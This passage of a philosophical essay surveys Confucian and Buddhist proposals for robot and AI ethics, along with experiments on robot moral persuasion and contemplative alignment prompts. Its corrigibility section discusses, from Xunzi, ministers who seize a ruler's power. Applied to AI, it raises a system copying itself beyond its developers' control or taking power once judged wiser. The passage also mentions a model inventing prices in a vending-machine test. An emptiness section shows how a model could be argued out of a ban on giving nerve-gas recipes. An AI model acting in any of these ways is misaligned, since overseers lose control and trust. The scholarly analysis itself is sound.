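In *Confucian robotic ethics* (2023), JeeLoo Liu, a philosopher at California State University, Fullerton, instead turns virtues from the *Analects* into seven rules for robots. The first is that "A robot must first and foremost fulfil its assigned role." It rests on loyalty, *zhong*, which Liu interprets as loyalty to one's role rather than to one's superior. The second rests on reciprocity, *shu*, Confucius's advice not to impose on others what you would not want yourself. It forbids a robot to inflict on people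 what they would least want if it has another option. Because robots have no wants of their own, Liu would give them a ranking of human preferences. The next four rules require a robot to be trustworthy, flexible, humble and respectful. Liu doesn't equate trustworthiness with a ban on lying, because a virtuous person sometimes lies. The last rule, based on *ren*, requires a robot to help people who ask for help in becoming better, and to refuse to help with projects that would bring out the worst in them.

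Liu tests the rules on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Under the rules, a robot driving the trolley should divert it, since limiting the damage is part of a driver's job. A robot that happens to be passing should do nothing. No robot, whatever its role, should push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. A utilitarian robot would save the five in all three situations, so it would act differently from Liu's in the last two. But Judith Jarvis Thomson, the American philosopher who gave the trolley problem its name, argued in 2008 that a driver may divert the trolley and a bystander may not. Part of her reasoning was that a bystander shouldn't impose a sacrifice on someone else that he wouldn't make himself, which is close to *shu*.

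Liu's self-driving car is more troubling. It would not hit a tree to avoid a busload of children, because its role is to keep its driver safe. Yet a human chauffeur has duties to other people on the road as well as to the passenger. Confucius taught that the name of a role carries a standard, so someone who doesn't behave as a ruler should is not truly a ruler. That helps when everyone knows what the role involves. For a new kind of machine, somebody has to decide whether its role is to put its passengers first or to protect other people on the road as well, and the manufacturer has a commercial reason to put passengers first. Liu reports a survey by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred to buy cars that would protect their passengers.

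Williams and colleagues doubt that engineers could directly program an earlier, three-rule version of Liu's list into a robot. They say such rules, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, are ambiguous and hard to compute, though designers could use them as questions to ask about a finished robot. The virtues also conflict with each other. In *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project*, Liu asked the public what a robot should do when loyalty conflicts with humaneness, or obedience with righteousness. Designers who followed the majority's answers would be using public preference to settle a Confucian question.

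### Rites instead of rights

The business ethicists Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler ask what people owe to robots. They start from a Boston Dynamics video in which employees kick the company's humanoid robot Atlas and hit it with a hockey stick. Philosophers who think robots could have moral status often ask whether robots should have rights. Kim and Strudler would instead give robots role obligations and treat them as participants in rites.

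Kim and Strudler define a rite as a series of acts, usually by more than one person, that carries symbolic meaning and through which the participants recognise the value of what they do together. A handshake is a small example, because both people know what to do without either pulling the other's arm up and down. Kim and Strudler borrow a comparison with basketball from the philosopher Craig Ihara. When a point guard fails to pass to an unguarded centre, anyone on the team can say that the guard played badly, but the centre doesn't complain that the guard violated her right to the ball. In the same way, an engineer who recklessly wrecks the robot Atlas has failed in his duty to the project. Kicking the robot to test its balance is acceptable, but kicking it for fun is bad for the kicker's character.

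Kant said much the same about cruelty to animals, so the verdict on kicking isn't new. Kim and Strudler also reject the American philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that a victim has a special standing to complain. If a man humiliates a colleague, a bystander can say that he behaved badly, but on Feinberg's view only the colleague can say "you wronged me". Most people would miss that standing if they lost it, but it seems easier to give up when the victim is a robot, because it may be impossible to wrong a robot.

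People are on the team too, which creates a difficulty. Kim and Strudler say that a robot can rightly have authority over humans when it is competent and committed to creating value for everyone involved. Their example is a robot that directs workers in an Amazon warehouse. A worker who hurts his back keeping to the robot's schedule needs to be able to complain on his own behalf, not just the team's. Kim and Strudler accept that the model works only in communities that resemble teams, and that people should fall back on individual rights elsewhere. But the company may see a warehouse as a team when the worker does not, and their theory doesn't settle whose view counts.

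### Robots that rebuke their users

The most sustained attempt to build and test Confucian robots comes from a group around Qin Zhu, who studies engineering ethics, and the roboticists Tom Williams and Ruchen Wen. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) turned to Confucius because rule-based Western theories had faced philosophical and computational problems. Williams and colleagues also had a practical worry, citing experiments in which people rated an unethical action as more permissible after a robot merely asked for clarification of an ambiguous order to perform it. Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) therefore argue that a morally competent robot must object when people propose to break shared norms, and must rebuke and blame them if necessary, even if doing so is impolite.

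The group then compared two ways of wording the objection. Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch a wallet that another person has left on a desk. In a norm-based refusal, the robot says that taking it would be stealing, which is wrong. In a role-based refusal, it says that the wallet belongs to its friend Sean and that a good friend wouldn't take it. The role-based refusal leaves the listener to work out what is wrong with the request, and the researchers hoped that this would make people reflect. But it also gives a worse reason, since taking a stranger's wallet would be theft too.

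Early results went against that hope. Wen, Jackson and colleagues found that role-based refusals were as good as norm-based ones at keeping people's trust and conveying the robot's reasoning, but possibly worse at prompting some kinds of self-reflection.

*Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication...* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports four online experiments with 316 American crowdworkers in total. Each participant counted the words "a", "an" and "the" in a passage, watched a video of a small NAO robot, and then did the same count in a second passage. The robot only thanked one group. It told a second group that anyone who accepted payment was obliged to provide good data, and a third that a good paid participant helps researchers by providing good data. The experiments differed in when participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to doing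 paid work well.

The researchers expected the norm-based wording to do better in so short an encounter, but the role-based wording did better on accuracy in one experiment, where participants filled in the questionnaire between the robot's reminder and the second count. The Bayes factor for the difference was about 8, meaning the data were about eight times as probable if the two wordings differed in effect as if they didn't. In another experiment, the role-based wording improved people's attitudes to careful work more than the norm-based wording did, with a Bayes factor of about 5. But only these two of the sixteen overall comparisons across the four experiments favoured an effect. The questionnaire also asked about doing "a job I am paid to do", which echoed the role-based message.

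Wen and colleagues suspected that the questionnaire had worked by making people reflect. To test this, Wen, Kim and colleagues had 119 people do the same task in a follow-up study, *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*. Half of them had to spend at least six minutes writing about what the robot had told them. Their errors fell by 3.6 on average, compared with 0.2 for the rest, and the Bayes factor for an effect of reflection was about 35. The Bayes factor for an effect of wording was 0.19, so the data were about five times as probable if it made no difference whether the robot spoke of roles or of norms. The study supports the Confucian emphasis on reflection only weakly, because every participant heard one of the two moral messages, so the experiment can't show whether six minutes of writing about anything else would have made people just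 as careful.

Role-based advice drew larger donations than duty-based advice in a laboratory study. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice*, gave students nine lottery tickets each and had a Pepper robot encourage them to donate some to fellow students in need. Those who heard about a universal duty to help gave a median of four tickets, and those who heard about their role as a friend and member of the university gave seven. With 61 participants, the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction. The role-based speech also mentioned "your friend" and the university's nickname for its students, so it may have worked by appealing to group loyalty.

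Tests of honesty were more discouraging. Across three studies with 1,693 participants, a robot's advice did not deter cheating, whether it appealed to rules, character or roles. In a die-rolling game, role-based advice did reduce cheating when a human gave it. This difference may fit the advice of Confucius's disciple Zixia in the *Analects* to win a ruler's trust before remonstrating, because otherwise the ruler will take it as slander.

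The group has since moved towards mixing ethical theories. Wen, Han and Williams, in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, argue for combining Confucian roles with deontological norms, which forbid or require kinds of action whatever their results. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, tested orders that were both wrong and difficult for the robot, such as throwing hot coffee at someone. They conclude that a robot should always give its moral reason for refusing, even if it also lacks the strength to obey.

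### A household robot and a stolen bicycle

A household robot records its owner wheeling a neighbour's bicycle into the garage. The next day he asks it to write an advertisement for the bicycle.

*Analects* 13.18 deals with a similar theft. The Duke of She tells Confucius about a man in his country so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that among upright people where he comes from, fathers cover for their sons and sons for their fathers. The verb translated here as "cover for", *yin*, can mean hiding something or not disclosing it. On the milder reading, the son won't accuse his father, but he doesn't lie or help hide the sheep, and he can still urge his father to return it.

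Confucians defend this silence by arguing that people first learn to care about others at home, so a state that makes children inform on their parents damages the source of the virtue it wants. That argument doesn't apply to a robot, which learned nothing about care from its owner. Liu excludes filial piety from robot ethics, partly because a machine devoted exclusively to its designer or adoptive parent could endanger everyone else. Under Liu's rules, the robot is closer to a minister, whose loyalty includes offering counsel. It would refuse to write the advertisement and would tell the owner why. It probably wouldn't call the police, since Confucius said that people should not meddle in the business of a post they don't hold.

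| Design | The advertisement | Reporting the theft | If the police ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against lying and aiding theft | Refuses | No, unless another rule requires it | Doesn't lie |
| The owner's preferences | Writes it | No | Lies if he wants it to |
| Everyone's preferences, added up | Probably refuses | Perhaps tells the neighbour | Probably tells them |
| Safety-minded design | Refuses and explains | Takes no secret action of its own | Leaves its records intact for a lawful request |
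| The son of *Analects* 13.18 | Urges his father to return it | No | Stays silent |
| Liu's rules | Refuses and explains | Probably not | Unclear, since trustworthiness could favour either side |

Until the police arrive, Liu's robot and the safety-minded one behave alike, but for different reasons. A safety-minded designer doesn't want the robot to report people on its own initiative, because it could be wrong (the neighbour may have sold the man the bicycle) and because millions of copies would make a formidable network of informers. The designer might change the rule if robots became reliable enough and courts supervised them closely, but the son would keep silent even if he were certain. Here the old text does prescribe a different action, though Western law partly allows this, since many legal systems excuse spouses or close relatives from testifying. Imperial Chinese law went further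 and punished children who accused their parents.

### Objecting without resisting correction

AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets the people responsible for it stop, change or retrain it. They worry that a system with firm moral views might resist. Remonstrance seems to let a system hold such views and still be corrigible. *Analects* 4.18 says children should remonstrate with their parents gently and, if the parents don't listen, remain respectful, not go against them, and not resent the work. An AI that followed this model would tell its developers that it thought a change was wrong, and then let them make it.

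The *Classic of Filial Piety* does not require a son to obey every order, so an AI modelled on him would not have to carry out wrong ones. When a disciple asks whether a son who obeys all his father's commands is filial, Confucius is indignant. He answers that in ancient times an emperor with seven ministers willing to argue with him kept his empire even if he had lost the Way, and that a father with such a son would not fall into wrongdoing. Xunzi adds that one should follow the Way rather than the ruler, and what is right rather than one's father. He allows a son to disobey if obedience would endanger his parents, disgrace them or make him act like a beast. None of this conflicts with corrigibility so long as the AI only refuses to do something itself, as when a robot declines to write an advertisement but still lets its owner switch it off.

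But Xunzi also praises behaviour that safety researchers would fear in an AI. His chapter on ministers describes four ways of opposing a ruler who is endangering the state. A minister can speak up and leave if the ruler ignores him, or speak up and die. He can gather other officials and force the ruler to change course. Or he can defy the ruler's orders, take over his power and reverse his policies. Xunzi calls all such ministers treasures of the state. His example of the last kind is the Lord of Xinling, who took command of the army of Wei against the king's wishes. Mencius held that ministers of the ruler's own family could depose him if he repeatedly ignored their warnings about serious faults. For software, even leaving could mean either stopping work or copying itself to a computer that its developers don't control.

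A designer who wants a corrigible AI therefore has to choose *Analects* 4.18 over Xunzi's chapter, and needs a reason to do so. One is that Xunzi could judge the Lord of Xinling by his record, whereas nobody can yet check an AI's character before giving it the chance to seize power. That reason holds for now, but it would lapse once people came to believe that a machine was wiser and better than they were. Many Confucians think superior virtue gives someone a claim to authority. Kim and Strudler extend the idea to robots, though they want people to object when a robot's authority becomes illegitimate. Liu thinks robots with the right role and preferences could conceivably join an uprising against injustice. A liberal would say that even a perfectly good machine has no right to rule people who haven't consented. A Confucian framework can prescribe something quite different from its Western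 competitors here, which makes it more dangerous.

How an objection should be made also depends on the role. As a teacher, Confucius could be harsh with his students, and compared one who slept during the day to rotten wood that nobody can carve. But *Analects* 4.18 tells children to be gentle when they object to their parents' conduct. The blame-laden rebukes that Zhu and colleagues recommend suit a robot that teaches or supervises, but they would be hard to reconcile with 4.18 if a household robot directed them at its owner.

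### Mencius, Xunzi and the training of models

A machine's character matters if people are to trust it to object at the right moments, and Confucians disagreed about how character forms. Mencius argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity before thinking of any reward. He called this feeling the sprout of humaneness, described similar sprouts of righteousness, propriety and wisdom, and thought moral education consisted in extending them. When a king spared an ox because he couldn't bear its frightened look, Mencius urged him to extend the same feeling to his subjects. He also warned against forcing moral growth, using the story of a farmer who killed his seedlings by tugging at them to help them grow.

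Xunzi compared people to crooked wood, which becomes straight only after a craftsman has steamed it and pressed it in a frame. He argued that people become good through *wei*, deliberate effort or artifice, with teachers and rituals shaping them as the frame shapes the wood. He thought the result was more than drill because students come to understand and approve of the standards.

Liu holds that robots lack Mencius's sprouts, the innate beginnings of virtue. On that view, only Xunzi offers hope for a moral machine, since he didn't require goodness in the raw material. Developers who train a model on a written constitution take a similar approach. But a language model that has learned to predict human writing is no longer raw material. It has learned from many descriptions of people pulling children out of danger, along with plenty of cruelty. A follower of Mencius could treat its decent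 responses as something like sprouts and start from the cases it already handles well. If a model is kind to a customer who has lost a parent, its trainers would show it what that case has in common with one in which a customer merely wants a refund.

The two approaches lead to different predictions about training. Suppose developers teach a model to be honest about refunds, then test whether it invents prices when it bargains with suppliers, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the vending-machine test. If a little training in one area makes the model honest in many, that favours Mencius's approach. If it has to learn honesty separately for each kind of task, that favours Xunzi's long pressing. Neither result would settle what human nature is like. The two philosophers would also diagnose failure differently. If a model behaved well in tests but badly in use, Mencius might say that the trainers had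 tugged at the seedlings and produced only a show of growth, which suggests a different kind of training. Xunzi might say that they had taken the wood out of the frame too soon, which suggests more of the same training.

### Whether a machine can be virtuous

Some Confucians think a machine could pass all these tests and still lack what makes a person good. Chenyang Li argues this carefully in *A Fundamental Difference between Virtuous Humans and Virtuous Robotic AI Systems* (2025), published in English in the journal *Theology and Science*. The Macau newspaper Hoje Macau later serialized it in Portuguese as *Uma diferença fundamental entre seres humanos virtuosos e sistemas de IA robótica* (2026).

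Li allows that robots can be virtuous. For Aristotle, a thing's virtue is excellence in its proper function, which doesn't require consciousness. The Confucian word for virtue, *de*, also applies beyond human beings. A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans floors thoroughly is a good one, and Paro, a Japanese therapeutic robot, responds gently, patiently and reliably to people with dementia. Some critics answer that nothing can be virtuous without intention, understanding and moral reasoning, but Li calls that argument circular.

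For Li, the fundamental difference is that engineers design AI systems for specific functions. Confucius said that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning a utensil with a set use. Unlike a vacuum cleaner, a person can ask whether they should be doing what they do, and Confucian self-cultivation is largely the habit of asking. The disciple Zengzi, for example, examined himself every day on whether he had been loyal, trustworthy and diligent in practising what he was taught.

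This separates people from Paro more clearly than from a general-purpose language model, which can both draft a contract and discuss grief. Some models also criticise and revise their own answers during training. But their developers choose the standard and decide when to stop, so the cultivation is still mostly the developers' work. Kim and Strudler use another passage, in which Confucius tells his disciple Zigong that he is a vessel, and a precious sacrificial one. They take it to show that people become sacred by taking part in rites, and want to extend that honour to robots. Read beside the remark about the gentleman, the passage sounds more like qualified praise.

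Confucius also despised the "village worthy", a man with whom nobody can find fault, and called him a thief of virtue. Kim and Strudler deny that a robot that behaves correctly without feeling anything is like this man, because his offence was pretending to have feelings he didn't have, which a robot needn't do. Their defence works for a warehouse robot, but not for a companion chatbot that tells a lonely user it has missed him.

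Such chatbots may also affect their users' virtue. Bella Pei Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues that Confucians value a positive kind of solitude as a condition of self-cultivation and real friendship. In *Best Friend or Cybermother?*, a talk at Duke University, Wang (2026) described AI companions as "cyber mothers" that invite dependency and regression. Wang also rejected the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to design advanced AI with something like maternal love. A designer who agreed with Wang might have a companion chatbot end some conversations early or suggest that a user try an evening alone. A chatbot trained on users' preferences would be unlikely to do either. Liu's last rule is more cautious, since it lets a robot help someone improve morally only if that person asks.

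### Whose roles, and how new

Critics of Confucianism often object that its roles are hierarchical. Few people mind if a robot ranks below its owner, but a robot that enforces ranks among people is more troubling. Williams and colleagues would drop the old subordination of wives, for instance by having robots recognise a relationship of spouse and spouse. But some of the inequality comes from who decides what the robot says. In the word-counting experiments, the robot reminded crowdworkers, who earned about a dollar for five minutes, what a good paid participant owes researchers, but not what researchers owe participants. By Confucius's standards this is only half of the relationship, since he told a duke that rulers should treat ministers with propriety and that ministers should serve rulers with loyalty. Wen and colleagues themselves warn that companies could use persuasive robots to push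 employees into overwork.

A machine may also have several roles at once. Suppose the household robot's owner bought it to look after his elderly mother, and he has taken money from her. The robot owes him discretion as his property and owes her protection as her carer. Liu's first rule requires it to fulfil its role but doesn't specify which one. A human nurse hired by the son would put the patient first because her profession requires it. The robot's makers could design it to do the same, but they would be taking that priority from nursing ethics, not from the five relationships or Liu's rules.

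Much of the rest has close Western parallels. Aristotle also thought that people become good through practice and good company, and his view that the virtues are neither natural nor contrary to nature falls between those of Mencius and Xunzi. Liu argues that robots need Confucian virtues rather than Aristotle's because Confucianism aims to cultivate superior people, and robots should be morally better than their makers. But Aristotle's ideal of the great-souled man was not meant for most people either. Care ethics shares Confucianism's concern with dependence and context, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars interpret Confucian ethics as a form of it. Wang's criticism of maternal AI does not clearly separate the two, because Noddings, who drew on the experience of mothers in her care ethics, would have said that a good mother wants her child to grow up.

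This work is independent mostly in its concepts. Liu, Kim and Strudler work at American universities. Zhu, Williams and Wen also did when they ran their experiments, which the US National Science Foundation and the Air Force funded. Wang, by contrast, has a post in Hong Kong.

Researchers can also reach role-based norms for AI without Confucius. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) draw on psychological research to describe four functions a relationship can serve: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. They argue that the mix of these functions determines what each party may expect. In their example, a user tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed, and it replies that it can't discuss his personal life and that he should look for help elsewhere. This may be a sensible limit for a mathematics tutor, but it is a serious failure for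 a mental health app. A Confucian would probably agree with both judgments, though he might want even the tutor to respond more kindly.

Earp and colleagues also describe the relationship between a person and a chatbot as layered, because the company that provides the chatbot shapes what passes between them. The classical relationships have no place for such a third party. A minister in ancient China might betray his ruler, but no outsider could change his loyalties overnight. A company can change a companion chatbot that quickly with a software update, and the user may never learn why it behaves differently.

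## Buddhist emptiness, non-self and care as design principles

Confucian writers mostly want machines with firm duties, whereas many Buddhist writers think firmness is part of the problem. The Buddha taught that suffering comes from craving. People want their pleasures, plans and selves to last, but these all change, and people hurt themselves and others by clinging to them. The cure is to see that neither the goal nor the self who wants it is fixed.

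AI safety researchers fear something similar in machines. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser does damage because it never questions its goal. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, compare such a system to a climber so set on reaching the top of Everest that he steps over an injured man. They argue that Buddhists have worked on the human version of the alignment problem for thousands of years, and that engineers could build what Buddhists have learned into a machine's model of the world instead of relying on external rules that a cleverer machine might get round.

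The comparison with human clinging is imperfect because clinging makes people suffer, which gives them a reason to stop. A paperclip maximiser may feel nothing, and by its own standards it loses nothing by pursuing only paperclips. Engineers would therefore have to apply the Buddhist remedy to a machine that has no wish to change, unlike the people to whom Buddhist teachers offer it.

### Four principles inside a machine

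Laukkonen and colleagues propose four principles: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. They describe each in terms of active inference, a neuroscience theory that the brain uses a model of the world to predict what it will sense, then reduces any error by revising the model or acting.

Mindfulness would be a layer that monitors the rest of the system. In their design, the lowest layer perceives and acts, a second controls what the first attends to, and the third, mindfulness, monitors the second. This third layer should detect harmful subgoals that the system has acquired without its makers' knowledge. In the vending-machine test, it might detect that "get a lower price" had turned into "invent a price history" before the message was sent.

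To do that, the layer needs a standard of honesty, because a monitor that judges nothing can't flag a lie. Laukkonen and colleagues, however, define mindfulness as non-judgmental awareness, a phrase modern meditation teachers made popular. An early Buddhist discourse offers a better model for this job. It compares mindfulness to a town's gatekeeper, who lets in people he knows and keeps strangers out.

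A system designed around emptiness would treat its beliefs, goals and values as provisional. This should prevent the runaway pursuit of a single goal and the harm of applying a rigid moral rule to a case its writers did not foresee.

Non-duality is the denial that self and other are ultimately separate. A non-dual system would model itself and its surroundings as one process, so it should have less reason to seize resources or fight for its own survival. The closest existing technique is to train a model to have similar internal activity when it processes statements about itself and statements about others. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues found that this reduced deception. But looking after someone also requires telling self and other apart. A care robot, for example, has to treat diabetes and a fear of needles as facts about its patient and not about itself. Laukkonen and colleagues accept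 this, and want the system to keep the working distinction and give up only the belief that the boundary is fundamental.

To motivate it to help others, a system designed for boundless care would give great weight to signs of their distress and treat their suffering as an error to reduce. Laukkonen and colleagues warn against "cold wisdom", in which a system recognises that every goal is empty but helps nobody, and "dumb compassion", in which it rushes to help without understanding what causes the distress. Care also has to allow for short-term distress that comes with long-term benefit, as when a child falls over while learning to walk.

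### Emptiness as low confidence in prior beliefs

Emptiness has the clearest mathematical form of the four. Suppose a system holds a prior belief with the value m0, and new evidence points to the value x. If p0 and p1 are the confidence it places in each, its revised belief is the weighted average

(p0·m0 + p1·x)/(p0 + p1)

A value of 1 means that a goal is right, and 0 means that it is wrong. An AI running a paperclip factory starts at m0 = 1 and then learns that its machines are injuring workers, which is evidence of x = 0 with p1 = 1. If the AI holds its goal with a confidence of p0 = 9, its estimate falls only to 0.9. If p0 = 1, its estimate falls to 0.5, and it has good reason to stop and ask.

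Laukkonen and colleagues write the idea in a more general form. Their system's revised belief is proportional to

p(o|s) · p(s)^α

where s is a possible state of the world, o is what the system observes, p(s) is its prior belief and α sets how far it relies on that belief. Lowering α flattens the prior. For bell-shaped beliefs, α simply multiplies p0, so setting α to 1/9 turns a confidence of 9 into a confidence of 1. They would prefer the system to reach a low α on its own, by learning that everything is impermanent. An agent that expects the world to change has reason to learn more from the latest evidence and less from old habits.

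The same loosening would weaken a prohibition on harm, because the formula treats a bad goal and a good rule alike. Suppose 1 now means "never help anyone make nerve gas", and a user argues persuasively that he needs the recipe to develop an antidote. As before, the rule then stands at 0.9 in the first system and 0.5 in the second. After nine such arguments, it stands at 0.5 in the first system, which began with a confidence of 9, and at 0.1 in the second.

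Only the ratio of p0 to p1 matters, so a system could hold its rules lightly and still be safe if it gave little weight to a stranger's arguments. With p0 = 1 and p1 = 0.1, the rule would fall only to about 0.91. But the system's safety would then depend on judging whose evidence to trust, which the doctrine of emptiness does not cover.

Laukkonen and colleagues concede that emptiness and non-duality may not be enough to make a system benevolent, so they add care. One of their sample constitutional clauses makes the relief of suffering "the foundational criterion" for interpreting the others. Yet they also want the system to treat every goal as provisional, and even to question the clauses about emptiness. If care is provisional too, a clever user can argue the system out of it. If care is exempt, the system has a fixed goal, and its safety depends on that goal being the right one.

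They could reply that care grows out of the insight that beings are not ultimately separate, so it is not a goal of its own. On that view, loosening the system's other beliefs would strengthen its compassion. But they acknowledge that people can misuse contemplative insights, as a sinister guru does. They think engineers could build a machine in which insight and good conduct always occur together, but their work does not yet show how.

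An older Buddhist answer comes from Nāgārjuna, an Indian thinker of about the second century whose arguments lie behind much of this work. He warned that emptiness can ruin those who misunderstand it, just as a snake can harm someone who picks it up the wrong way. He distinguished ultimate truth, in which nothing has a fixed nature, from conventional truth, in which promises and thefts still count as real. A monk who understands emptiness therefore still keeps his vow not to kill. A designer who followed Nāgārjuna could leave p0 high for prohibitions and lower it for ambitions, but most of the safety would then come from the list of prohibitions.

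A close Western competitor is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that machines should be uncertain about what people want, because this gives them a reason to ask questions and to let people switch them off. Russell assumes there is a fact about what people want, so a machine that learned it would become confident and stop asking, whereas Laukkonen and colleagues hold that there is no final answer to learn. In the weighted average, confidence normally adds up, so each piece of evidence worth 1 raises p0 by 1 and the system becomes harder to change with experience. If a designer halved the accumulated confidence before each new piece of evidence, p0 would level off near 2 however long the system ran. The two machines might behave alike at first, but after ten years Russell's could stop consulting its owner about matters it had settled, while the other would still ask.

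*Measuring the Machine* (2026) applies Nāgārjuna differently, arguing that a model's values are empty because they arise only from prompts, training data, architecture and culture together. On this view, testers would need to vary the setting instead of looking for values stored inside the model.

### What the tests found

Laukkonen and colleagues tested the principles by writing them into prompts for GPT-4o. They took 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of requests designed to draw harmful answers on subjects such as violent crime, self-harm and defamation. GPT-4o answered each request on its own and then with each of six added prompts. Four of these described one principle each. A fifth, "prior relaxation", had the model write down its own biases and the possible harms before it answered. The sixth combined all four principles. GPT-4o also scored every answer from 0 to 100.

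| Prompt | Mean score | Gain over no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 (p = 0.19) |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

Every gain except the one for emptiness was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The gain for the combined prompt was nearly one standard deviation of the scores (Cohen's d = 0.96).

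But the score measured more than safety. Harmfulness counted for 20% of it, while depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance together counted for 40%. The combined prompt told the model to show compassion, which the grader then rewarded. A rise of 38 points on wisdom, tone and guidance would account for the whole gain even if the answers were no less harmful.

Laukkonen and colleagues' examples suggest that this happened in some cases. When a student who hadn't studied asked for help with cheating, the model refused in one sentence under the plain condition. Under the care prompt, it also refused, but more sympathetically, and suggested talking to the teacher. Under both conditions, the model refused to give a man psychological tricks to stop his girlfriend leaving and advised him to respect her choice. The prompt made more difference when someone asked for the easiest way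 to attack a person's character. Plain GPT-4o gave some advice on how to do it, while the contemplative version proposed respectful dialogue.

The experiment had no control prompt of similar length giving ordinary moral advice. The combined prompt includes a question about what harm different responses might cause, which any safety-minded designer could add, so it's unclear how much of the gain depends on Buddhist ideas. The emptiness prompt, the most distinctively Buddhist of the four, had the smallest effect. It also told the model to treat its directives as "contextually sensitive guidelines rather than fixed imperatives". That didn't lower the score, but the test used single requests with no pushback, and loosened confidence in the directives would be most dangerous when a user argues against them.

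A test like this can show that a paragraph of advice changes what one model writes in reply, but not that the model holds its beliefs more loosely or that the effect would last through a long task such as running the vending machine. Laukkonen and colleagues call the test a pilot and want to move on to changes inside the system.

In a later version, Laukkonen and colleagues added the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They report that the contemplative prompts increased cooperation and joint reward, with an effect size (Cohen's d) above 7. Cohen's d divides a difference by the spread of the results, so the value is probably this high in large part because a model's play varies little from run to run.

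Shimo, an independent developer, got much smaller effects in *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*. Three models played 20 rounds against each of six fixed strategies, with and without the four principles. Each player earned 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and the other player nothing. Cooperation rose from 52.5% to 99.2% in Qwen 2.5 7B (effect size 1.11), from 61.7% to 70% in Qwen 3.5 9B (0.18), and from 75% to 87.5% in GPT-4o-mini (0.32).

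Against an opponent that always defected, the contemplative Qwen 2.5 cooperated in 19 of 20 rounds and lost 96 to 1. This is dumb compassion in Laukkonen and colleagues' sense. But the same forgiveness helped against an opponent that defected once and then copied its partner's last move. The contemplative model restored cooperation and scored 57, while the plain model fell into mutual defection and scored about 23, judging by the payoffs.

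Shimo concludes that smarter models resist ethical prompts. One trial on each of three models can't establish this, especially as the prompt had a larger effect on GPT-4o-mini than on Qwen 3.5. Models that already cooperate also have less room to improve.

A later and broader study, *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026), gave a 171-word contemplative prompt to eight models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The prompt shifted more than half of the models' positions on a survey of worldviews. Their answers moved toward the views that truth is relative and that nature is conscious, and away from the view that people have an inborn inclination to evil. They also described the world as safer, which brought them closer to the average human answer.

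Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that the prompt also improved safety. Their main safety test used 300 requests involving hazardous science and labelled each answer only as safe or unsafe, so a compassionate tone didn't count towards the score. The test is therefore better evidence than the AILuminate pilot. But letting two copies of a model talk to each other also made safe responses more common, so a model doesn't need the four principles to get such a benefit. A belief that people aren't inclined to evil could also make a model easier to deceive.

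All three of these researchers had worked on the earlier proposal, so the safety result still has no independent replication. In *Toward Contemplative LLM*, Sprigler, Bogard and colleagues (2026) describe a framework that could run the same prompts across many models and benchmarks, but they had not yet finished the part for contemplative prompts.

### Care as the measure of intelligence

Laukkonen and colleagues took the idea of boundless care partly from *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022) by Thomas Doctor, Olaf Witkowski, Elizaveta Solomonova, Bill Duane and Michael Levin. Levin, a biologist, describes any agent by its "light cone", the region of space and time it can try to affect. A bacterium responds to the sugar around it over the next few minutes. A dog cares about its home and its evening meal. A person can work to end a famine on another continent, or plant a forest that will mature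 after her death.

Doctor and colleagues propose that intelligence grows with the range of things an agent can care about. In Mahayana Buddhism, a bodhisattva vows to free all sentient beings from suffering, however long it takes, so the range of a bodhisattva's care has no limit. Laukkonen and colleagues also argue that care drives intelligence. If it does, machines should become more compassionate as they become more intelligent.

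Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so intelligence need not come with care. The paperclip maximiser is a difficult case for Doctor and colleagues because it is concerned with every atom on earth and plans for the distant future. They could answer that it ignores nearly everything about the beings made of those atoms. But a skilled torturer pays close attention to his victim's distress. To exclude him, they have to say that care includes minding distress because it is bad for the person who feels it. That is compassion in the ordinary sense, which a very intelligent agent could lack.

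The proposal still gives engineers something useful to measure. A company might test whether its delivery-planning system flags, without being asked to check, that the schedule leaves drivers no time to eat. A system that did so would have a wider range of concern than one that only found slightly faster routes.

### Suffering, craving and attention

Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, developed a Buddhist ethics of AI in his 2020 book, *The Ethics of AI and Robotics*. It starts from the claim that all sentient beings want to avoid pain. According to Ziesche's summary, it therefore requires everyone involved with AI to practise continual self-cultivation, working towards the complete elimination of suffering.

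Hongladarom applies this to facial recognition, which he would allow only if someone could show that it reduces suffering or promotes well-being. If the police wanted to use it in a railway station, a lawyer concerned with rights would ask whether the law allows it and whether passengers have consented. Hongladarom would ask for evidence that it will reduce suffering overall, counting the suffering of people it wrongly identifies.

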